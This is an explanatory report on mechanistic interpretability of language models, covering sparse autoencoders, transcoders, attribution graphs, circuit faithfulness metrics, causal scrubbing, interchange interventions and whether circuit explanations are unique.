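# Faithfulness, feature stability and causal control in the interpretability of large language models

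## How features and circuits are extracted from a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by describing the computation inside it. Much of the work concerns large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers choose how such a model learns, but they do not write the rules it follows. Training encodes those rules in billions of numbers, and nobody can simply read them off. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists its aims as evaluating, predicting and controlling what models do. Researchers usually start by breaking the model's internal activity into *features*, each of which should stand for one property, such as "this text is in Hebrew". They then trace how features influence one another on the way to an output, and call the resulting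 network of influences a *circuit*.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Attention lets the computation at the end of a sentence use information about a name near its beginning.

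Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there. For one token at layer $l$, leaving out some technical scaling steps,

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} + \text{attention}^{(l)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big).$$

This running vector is the *residual stream*. At any layer, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added to it, so researchers can analyze each contribution separately. Most of the methods below depend on this. An *activation* is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token, such as the residual stream at that layer or the output of the MLP.

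Inside an MLP, one matrix expands the incoming vector into a longer list, a nonlinear function acts on each entry, and a second matrix brings the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. ReLU, the simplest nonlinear function in common use, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

### Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

Neurons are the obvious place to look for meaning, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Some neurons have a clear meaning, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs like these is called *polysemantic*.

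The leading explanation for why single neurons respond to several features is *superposition*, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap a little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explores this in very small networks, including one that has to store five features in two dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the example of three colours in two dimensions. Suppose the directions for red, green and blue lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. A vector of length 1 pointing along red measures 1 in the red direction and −0.5 in each of the other two. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving only red. When red and green occur together, each measures only 0.5, so the scheme works well as long as the colours seldom coincide. No neuron represents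 just one colour. If the first neuron's axis points along the red direction, its value still changes with green and blue, and the second neuron's value depends on both green and blue.

Language seems to suit this kind of storage because each token involves only a few of the many things a model might need to represent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that most features that could interfere with each other are not active at the same time, so rare features are the natural candidates for sharing space.

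Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models, and Barez and colleagues stress that polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues show how such neurons can arise without superposition. In their example, a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common features A, B, C and D never occur together and each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the next token perfectly when A occurs and must guess among three options the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though no features are in superposition.

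### Sparse autoencoders

If the meaningful units are directions, the task is to find them. The working assumption is that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions out of a long list. Researchers call the list a *dictionary*, and a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns one. It has an encoder, which computes how strongly each feature is present in an activation $x$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $x$ from those strengths:

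$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

Here $f$ holds the feature strengths, the columns of $W_d$ are the feature directions, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. Ideally the penalty would count the active features, but a count changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. The penalty uses the sum of the strengths instead. Each direction must also have a length of 1, because otherwise training could make the penalty almost zero by making every strength tiny and every direction long.

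As a small example, suppose a token in a Hebrew contract has the activation $x = (2,\ 1.88,\ 2.34)$ and the dictionary holds four features. The feature labels are like those that Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* lists for a real SAE, but the numbers are invented. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, subtracts 0.1 from each match, and has $b_d = 0$.

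| Feature | Direction | Match with $x$ | Strength after offset and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew text | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Legal language | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Nutrition statements | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.1 | 0 |
| DNA sequences | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −2.704 | 0 |

Two features survive, and the decoder adds them up:

$$\hat{x} = 1.9\,(1,0,0) + 2.9\,(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8) = (1.9,\ 1.74,\ 2.32).$$

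The squared error is 0.03. With $\lambda = 0.2$ the penalty is $0.2 \times 4.8 = 0.96$, for a total of 0.99. Using the first three features at strengths 2, 3 and 0.1 would give an exact reconstruction, but the penalty would be $0.2 \times 5.1 = 1.02$. Training therefore favours the two-feature reconstruction, even though it is slightly wrong. The strengths of those two features are also a little too low, at 1.9 and 2.9 instead of 2 and 3, an effect known as shrinkage. Newer designs avoid this. A top-k SAE keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the others to zero, while a JumpReLU SAE keeps only the strengths above a learned threshold and does not change them.

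Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a 512-neuron MLP. The training uses no labels. A person or another language model names the features afterwards by reading the passages on which each is most active and looking for what they have in common. The training objective also doesn't account for how the language model goes on to use the activation.

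### From representation to computation

An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it. Suppose one SAE feature before an MLP represents Polish surnames, and another feature after the MLP activates on the same token. To connect the two, a researcher has to trace the computation through the MLP's many neurons, each of which applies a nonlinearity. An experiment on a single input can show that the first feature mattered for the second on that input, but not whether English surnames would have had the same effect. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) use this example in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* to argue for using transcoders instead.

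A *transcoder* has almost the same equations as an SAE but a different target. It receives the input of an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

with the loss $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$. Where an SAE models a representation, a transcoder models a step of computation, and it can take the MLP's place in the running model. Links between features then become simple. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one on the same token is

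$$(\text{strength of the earlier feature}) \times (\text{its decoder vector} \cdot \text{the later feature's encoder vector}).$$

The dot product is fixed once training ends, so only the earlier feature's strength varies between inputs. If the dot product is 0.4 and the earlier feature has strength 3 on some token, it contributes 1.2 to the later feature on that token. It contributes nothing on tokens where it is inactive.

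A standard transcoder covers one layer, and this can make circuits long. Imagine that a model identifies Texas at layer 5 and that the MLPs of the next four layers keep reinforcing the signal. Separate transcoders need a Texas feature in each of those layers, and the circuit turns into a chain of near-copies. The *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, allows one feature to do the whole job. A CLT feature reads from the residual stream at its own layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each. The predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is a sum over all the layers up to it:

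$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the strengths of the features that read at layer $\ell'$. All layers train together, on the sum of their reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty. The price is size. A model with 30 layers needs 465 decoder matrices for a CLT, against 30 for per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

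Few groups have to train transcoders from scratch. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses existing transcoders for the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 model families, and existing cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for two smaller models. Per-layer transcoders also remain usable for finding circuits. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses a set for Qwen 3 with 163,840 features in each transcoder.

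### Building an attribution graph

Replacing all the MLP outputs with a CLT's predictions gives a *replacement model*, which keeps the original's attention layers. This model only approximates the original, and small errors in early layers can grow in later ones, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for a given prompt, called the *local replacement model*. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales its vectors, and hold both fixed. At each layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's prediction. With these error terms, the local replacement model matches the original's output on that prompt exactly.

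Freezing attention and rescaling also leaves the thresholds on the features as the only nonlinear steps, so the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones. The *attribution graph* shows these sums. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. Each link's weight is the strength of the source times its fixed effect on the target through all direct paths. These include paths through attention heads to later tokens, but the graph doesn't show why the heads attended where they did.

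Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. An algorithm prunes the graph to the nodes and links with the most influence on the output, which still leaves hundreds of nodes. Researchers then sort features with similar roles into groups by hand. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, do this for a prompt that asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model correctly answers "Austin". In their simplified graph, features for Dallas feed features for Texas, the word "capital" feeds features that promote naming a capital, and the two routes meet in features that promote the word "Austin". Grouping features takes considerable human judgement, because someone has to decide what each feature means and which differences between features can be ignored.

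### Intervening on the model

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing something inside the original and observing the effect. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average or to its value on another input. If the behaviour disappears, the component mattered. *Activation patching* runs the model on one input while inserting an activation recorded from another, and measures how much the output changes. Researchers can also find coarser circuits directly in the original model by repeating patching over many components and prompts, with attention heads and whole MLPs as the nodes.

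*Steering* adds a chosen direction to an activation, or holds part of the activation fixed, to push the output one way. In the Dallas example, a researcher can suppress the Texas features and activate features for California, and if the graph is right, the model should answer "Sacramento". *Probing* trains a simple classifier to read a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from activations, without changing the model. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may or may not use it.

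An explanation produced this way raises three questions. The first is whether it is true of the model, so that the model really reaches "Austin" by way of Texas. Researchers call this faithfulness, and it is in doubt from the start because the features belong to a second network that only imitates the model. The second question is stability, or whether another training run would produce the same features and so the same explanation, given that the second network starts training from random numbers. The third is causal control, or whether turning a feature up or down changes the model's behaviour as the explanation predicts.

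## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation can predict every answer a model gives and still be wrong about how the model reaches those answers, so this report distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it reproduces the model's outputs on the inputs tested, and *mechanistic faithfulness* if it does so by the same intermediate steps as the model.

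Sorting algorithms, which Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses as an analogy, show the difference. Selection sort finds the smallest remaining number and swaps it into the next place from the left. Insertion sort takes the next number along and slots it into position among the numbers before it. Here is what each does to the same list:

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
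|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection sort | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 1, 4, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Insertion sort | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The two algorithms agree on every list, so inputs and outputs alone cannot distinguish them. Changing the memory partway through can. If someone overwrites the last number with 0 after step 2, selection sort ends with 1, 2, 0, 4, because it never returns to the places it has already filled, while insertion sort ends with 0, 2, 3, 4. If a program runs insertion sort, describing it as selection sort gives the right output for every list but the wrong account of how the program produces it.

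With neural networks the mistake can matter in practice, because an explanation usually matches the model only on the inputs someone has tried. Olah points out that a different mechanism may generalise differently to unfamiliar inputs. Whether a model's written reasoning is faithful is a separate question. It concerns whether the text a model writes before answering reflects what produced the answer.

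### Plausible, complete, minimal and simple explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. The route from Dallas to Texas to Austin is plausible because a person would probably take it, but that is not evidence that the model does. Barez and colleagues warn that interpretability researchers often measure how understandable an explanation is and focus less on its faithfulness, which favors persuasive explanations.

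An explanation is incomplete if it leaves out parts of the model that can also produce the behaviour. A circuit may produce the behaviour alone and still be incomplete in this sense. The usual test is to remove the circuit and see whether the behaviour disappears. The whole model is a perfectly faithful and complete circuit for anything it does, but it explains nothing, so a circuit should also be minimal, with no parts it does not need. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that removing 20% of the links from two published circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

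Simplicity is how cleanly an explanation describes the mechanism. According to Olah, a lack of simplicity makes an explanation harder to understand, since a correct explanation may use many features where one would do. A lack of mechanistic faithfulness is worse, because it makes the explanation untrue.

### The usual circuit score

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. The most studied example is *indirect object identification* (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". A common measure $m$ is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. The faithfulness score is then

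$$F = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{fully ablated model})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{fully ablated model})}.$$

An $F$ of 1 means that the circuit favors the correct name as strongly as the full model does, and 0 means that it does no better than a model with everything ablated. Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the circuit 3.3 and the fully ablated model 0.5. Then $F = 2.8/3.5 = 0.8$, which looks good. But testing the same circuit in the same model with another kind of ablation might give 2.0 for the circuit and 1.5 for the fully ablated model, and then $F = 0.5/2.5 = 0.2$.

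The score can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so it is not an ordinary percentage. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), 125 of 817 measured scores lie outside that range, with extremes of −0.85 and 2.49. This happens partly because the full model and the ablated model sometimes score almost the same, which makes the denominator tiny.

### How the choice of ablation changes the result

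The invented numbers above are plausible. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices that go into such a test, including the replacement value, the token positions affected, and whether the researcher cuts whole components or only the links between them. Each of the seven earlier studies they compared used a different combination.

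They then retested the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had mapped by hand in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The original test replaced attention heads with their average outputs and found that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, a score calculated by dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's, without a baseline. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. At the token positions that the circuit specified, the median was well above 100%, even though this test matched the original hypothesis most closely. Ablating at every token position lowered the score.

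Part of the reason is that different ablations remove different information. Replacing an activation with its average keeps whatever is constant across the prompts, such as the fact that a name should come next, while setting it to zero removes that too. Miller and colleagues found a clear example in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which reports what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One link in the model carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing the link's activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, and the link can be left out of the circuit. Setting the activation to zero destroys the position information, so the link must be included. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on this model. Once Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to work on links and judged them by the matching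 kind of ablation, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

Some of the disagreement between scores is legitimate. A researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 decides that a name comes next should use zero ablation, while one who assumes a name comes next and wants to know how GPT-2 chooses it should use mean ablation. Other differences are harder to defend. Dividing one average by another gives a lower IOI score than averaging the percentages for each prompt. The percentages for individual prompts sometimes reached tens of thousands.

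*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) attributes very bad scores on prompts with small denominators to the metric itself. If the model prefers the correct name by only 0.01 and the circuit prefers it by 1, the percentage version of the metric gives 10,000%, even though little may be wrong with the circuit. But this arithmetic does not explain every failure on individual prompts.

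*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the circuit and the model choose the same answer, which avoids the division, and separated prompts the model gets right from those it gets wrong. With average activations as the replacement, four IOI circuits matched 97.3–99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. The hand-made circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. Its score fell to 0.644 when the replacement activations came from other prompts.

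A high average can easily hide this because GPT-2 seldom fails at the task. It made 225 errors on one test set of 26,000 prompts, so a circuit that always chose the correct name would agree with the model more than 99% of the time. GPT-2 also tends to have low confidence when it makes an error, so small inaccuracies in a circuit can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by comparing errors with correct answers of similar confidence. The gap narrowed in several other tasks but remained for every IOI circuit.

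The hand-made circuit captured much of how GPT-2 reaches correct answers but omitted parts of the model that cause many of its errors. Adding 63 combinations of attention head and token position to the circuit raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues regard reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation.

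### Whether the model depends on the circuit

A circuit that works on its own may not be necessary to the model. GPT-2 has "backup" heads that copy the correct name when the heads that normally do so are disabled. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore adds a score called *kill*, which reaches 1 when removing the circuit has the same effect as patching every component under study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a similar measure called *completeness*, on which a perfect circuit scores 0 because none of the behaviour should remain once the circuit is removed.

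Tests that keep only a set of components and tests that remove it can give conflicting results. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) describes a set of attention heads in a Llama model that performed well when all the other heads were set to zero, but removing the set did much less harm than removing the circuit. The good score could reflect redundancy, or setting the other heads to zero could have silenced some that were lowering performance.

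Even a large drop in performance after a circuit is removed may not show that the circuit is specific to the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLPs, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. A second method of finding circuits gave a difference of 5.4 points. Circuits built from single MLP neurons were much more specific, but they varied so much between examples that the neurons found in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. The two methods also found largely different circuits for the same task, which raises the question of whether a behaviour has only one correct explanation.

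### A common benchmark

Nobody can compare methods if every group chooses its own ablation. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixes the tasks, the models and the replacement activations. Each replacement comes from a paired prompt, such as the same question with the answer options reordered. The benchmark also measures circuits at many sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's links, so that nobody can pick a convenient size.

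Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two aims, and they give each its own measure. The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve of $F$ against circuit size, and is higher when circuits contain parts that help with the task. The *integrated circuit–model distance* (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line $F = 1$. It is 0 when circuits of every size match the model exactly, so it is closer to behavioural faithfulness. The best CPR for IOI in Gemma 2 was 3.20. Such circuits prefer the correct answer much more strongly than the model does, so they perform the task well without matching the model's behaviour.

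The best method overall was a form of *attribution patching*, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each link without testing the links one by one. Its CMD for IOI in GPT-2 was 0.03, against 0.75 for randomly chosen links. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams improved on some of these results by combining several methods or discarding links whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. The gains on CMD were small, for instance from 0.03 to 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2.

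A low CMD doesn't establish which mechanism the model uses. To check circuits against a known answer, Mueller and colleagues trained an additional model to perform IOI with a circuit they had specified. They measured the probability that a method ranks a link from the true circuit above a link from outside it. The best method scored 0.81. Exact patching, which had the lowest CMD on GPT-2, scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random rankings. The comparison between the two exact patching results is only suggestive, because they come from different models and Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples due to its slowness. Researchers can make this check only in models whose circuit they already know.

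### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far show which parts of a model matter, but they don't check claims about what those parts compute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a method that checks these claims by making every swap of activations that an explanation implies should be harmless.

Take an example from the post. A network receives three numbers, and the hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first is above 3, part B checks whether the second is above 3, and part D checks whether at least one of them is. A further part, C, supposedly doesn't matter. The test then runs as follows:

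1. Pick a reference input, say (5, 6, 7), and start from the output, working backwards.
2. D needs a value from A. Choose a random input on which A's supposed answer is the same, such as (8, 0, 4), whose first number is also above 3. Use A's activation from that input.
3. Do the same for B with another random input whose second number is above 3. Take C's activation from any input at all.
4. Repeat the procedure inside A and B. A should depend only on the first number, so its second and third numbers come from a random input.
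5. Run D on this mixture, repeat for many reference inputs, and compare the average performance with that of the untouched model.

If performance collapses, the hypothesis is incomplete or wrong. The replacements are real activations from the dataset, so each part still receives the kind of values it normally does, which zeros or averages would not guarantee.

Redwood Research tested this on a small transformer that decides whether brackets balance. On a scale where 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels, the full hypothesis recovered 72%. Less detailed versions recovered 84% and 88%, since they made fewer claims that could fail. A simple account of *induction*, in which a model that has seen "A B" predicts B after the next A, recovered 35%. Adding several pathways to the account raised this to 86%.

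Passing the test does not prove an explanation true. If two properties always occur together in the dataset, the method cannot distinguish a part that detects one from a part that detects the other. An incomplete hypothesis can also score too well. Some parts of a model suppress a rule of thumb where it would give wrong answers, and on data where the rule works, those parts only lower performance. Scrambling them improves performance, which can offset the effect of something else the hypothesis has missed.

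One of the developers later wrote that the team had given up interpretability because of these results, and that nobody had yet produced a very faithful explanation of any model larger than a toy model. Another developer replied that the method had worked well on small models, including networks trained on modular arithmetic.

### Interchange interventions

An *interchange intervention* also swaps activations between inputs, but the swap should change the answer in a way the explanation predicts. Mueller and colleagues illustrate it with addition. The hypothesis is that a language model adds two-digit numbers as people do at school, with some feature holding the carried 1:

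1. Write the hypothesis as a small program with a variable for the carry.
2. Run the program on 17 + 25, where the carry is 1, but set the variable to its value for 30 + 47, which is 0. The program now outputs 32 instead of 42.
3. Run the language model on 17 + 25, replacing only the proposed carry feature with its value from 30 + 47.
4. See whether the model also outputs 32, and repeat over many pairs. The share of pairs on which the two agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

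A wrong choice of feature will usually fail on some pairs if the pairs are well chosen, but otherwise the test can be too easy. On multiple-choice questions, swapping Gemma 2's entire activation at the best layer moved the answer token correctly in 100% of cases, because the swap also transferred everything else in the activation. Mueller and colleagues therefore include pairs in which the answer's position and its letter both change, so that a feature for position gives a different result from a feature for the letter.

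Failure is harder to interpret. For the carry, Gemma 2 performed at chance and Llama 3.1 reached 65% at best. The models may not use a carry, or they may store it in a form that the methods cannot pick out. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes the underlying limitation that someone must first think of the right hypothesis to test.

The benchmark used the same procedure to compare ways of finding features. *Distributed alignment search*, which trains directions to pass the interchange test, did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual entries of the activation vector. For the position of the correct answer in Gemma 2, the best-layer accuracies were 93% for the trained directions, 84% for individual entries and 65% for sparse autoencoder features. The trained directions have an advantage because the hypothesis being tested is used to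 train them. The comparison also leaves out every example the model gets wrong, so it has the same limitation that Zhang and colleagues found in circuit scores.

### Five dimensions of evaluation

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues propose judging any interpretability method on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of intervening? | Correlation between scores and measured effects |
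| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Share of inputs on which intervening on them has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Do the findings survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement between runs with different random seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | Performance lost without them, or kept with only them |
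| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in predicting the model's behaviour on new inputs |

These terms do not exactly match the older ones. "Attribution faithfulness" refers to the accuracy of importance scores, while the usual circuit score falls under causal validity, as a measure of sufficiency. The formula for sufficiency also differs, because it divides the circuit's performance by the model's without subtracting a baseline. The invented circuit above, which scored 0.8 and 0.2 under two kinds of ablation, would score 0.825 and 0.5 with this formula. Comparing results therefore requires checking the formula as well as the ablation.

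None of the five dimensions is mechanistic faithfulness itself. The closest test is the interchange intervention. Barez and colleagues recommend it under causal validity, along with comparisons against same-sized random sets of parts. They call the framework a starting point. Its thresholds for success have little theoretical basis, and measuring all five dimensions may be impractical in large studies.

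## Whether a behaviour has only one correct explanation

A faithful explanation matches the model, but a different explanation might match it just as well. An explanation is *identifiable* if the data and the criteria allow no other, apart from trivial relabellings of it. The term comes from statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if enough data would determine its value.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example of a behaviour without a single correct explanation. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher sets one part to zero, the other still produces the right output for both inputs. The circuits consisting of A alone, B alone, and both together therefore all reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a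 tie between A and B, and neither fully describes the network, which contains both pathways.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Nobody can list every possible explanation of a large language model, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained MLPs on Boolean functions and kept them small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An explanation had to state which simpler logic gates the network combines to compute XOR, and which neurons compute each gate. Two explanations were incompatible if they gave different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

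Méloux and colleagues compared two ways of searching, which correspond to the circuit tests and interchange interventions described earlier:

| | Where-then-what | What-then-where |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Every circuit that reproduces XOR alone | An algorithm that computes XOR |
| Next step | Assign a logic gate to each neuron in the circuit | Look for neurons that hold the algorithm's intermediate values |
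| Standard for passing | No output errors, and gates consistent with the activations | Interchange intervention accuracy of 100% |
| Passed in the XOR network | 85 circuits with about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total | 159 placements of two algorithms |
| Median as hidden layers grew from 2 to 5 neurons | From 38 to 910,000 | From 8 to 3,700 |

The second search of the XOR network tested only two candidate algorithms, and both passed. Among the networks of different sizes, fewer than 2% had exactly one passing placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit search for these networks skipped the densest circuits to save time, so its counts are too low.

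One circuit can have many interpretations partly because an activation can take many values, and someone has to choose the cut-off between "off" and "on". In another XOR network, one neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are 1. The neuron computes NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) if the cut-off is −0.003, and NOR (1 only when both inputs are 0) if it is 0.321. A second neuron can be read in the same two ways. The circuit makes equal sense whether the first neuron is NAND and the second NOR, or the other way round. In all, it has 24 valid interpretations.

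Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, although the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. Training to a much lower error reduced the number of passing algorithms only modestly. Adding noise to the inputs roughly halved the number of circuits but increased the total number of interpretations.

### When any algorithm fits any network

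Researchers use an *alignment map* to find the part of an activation to swap in an interchange intervention. The map is a reversible function that rewrites the activation as a new list of numbers, some of which represent one of the algorithm's variables. If the network responds to the swaps as the algorithm would, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, which makes the notion trivial. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs always produce different activations, that some activation at each layer can produce each output, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.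 These assumptions are roughly true of language models.

If every input leaves a distinct activation, a complex enough map can identify the input from the activation, compute the value the algorithm's variable should have and store it in the numbers reserved for that variable. After a swap, the map can produce an activation that makes the network give the output the algorithm calls for. The map itself is computing the algorithm, so a match between the network and the algorithm is not evidence that the network does.

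Sutter and colleagues then showed that researchers can train such maps in practice, even for networks that cannot do the task. They used the IOI task and Pythia, a family of openly released language models. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the two. A non-linear map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

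The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which in these experiments rotate or reflect the activation space. Distributed alignment search normally uses these maps. The restriction assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that the model stores each variable along fixed directions. If the model stores a variable in some other way, a linear map can miss it.

Some evidence supports the assumption. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of the linear map rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, as one would expect if the map reads the model's mechanism. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do so when they learn to repeat sequences. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn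 the link between the map's accuracy and the model's performance into a formal justification. Their linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may have learned part of the task too.

Simple maps do not guarantee a unique explanation either. In the XOR network with the NAND and NOR neurons, Méloux and colleagues found four formulas that passed the interchange test, in a total of twelve placements, even though each placement mapped every intermediate gate to a single neuron.

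### How much circuits vary in language models

Researchers can't list every candidate circuit in a language model, but they can repeat a search and see whether it returns the same circuit. They usually measure overlap with the *Jaccard index*, the number of links two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 links each that share 72 have an index of 72/128, or about 0.56.

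Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found about that average in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* when they redrew the prompts 100 times from the same dataset. They tested attribution patching on GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

The settings of the method can matter even more. On a task where the model has to name a year later than the one in the prompt, two reasonable settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 links for the same Llama model, with only three links in common. The circuits' answers differed from the model's on 20% and 19% of prompts. On IOI the overlap fell to 0.07, but this is weaker evidence of rival explanations because the circuits' answers differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts.

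Variation like this is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it, because noise from small samples or approximate scores could also cause it. Such noise can be reduced, whereas non-identifiability would persist even with unlimited data. Some of the variation does seem to be noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* introduces a better way of scoring links, which makes circuits at least as consistent, and often more consistent, when the data is redrawn, with similar faithfulness.

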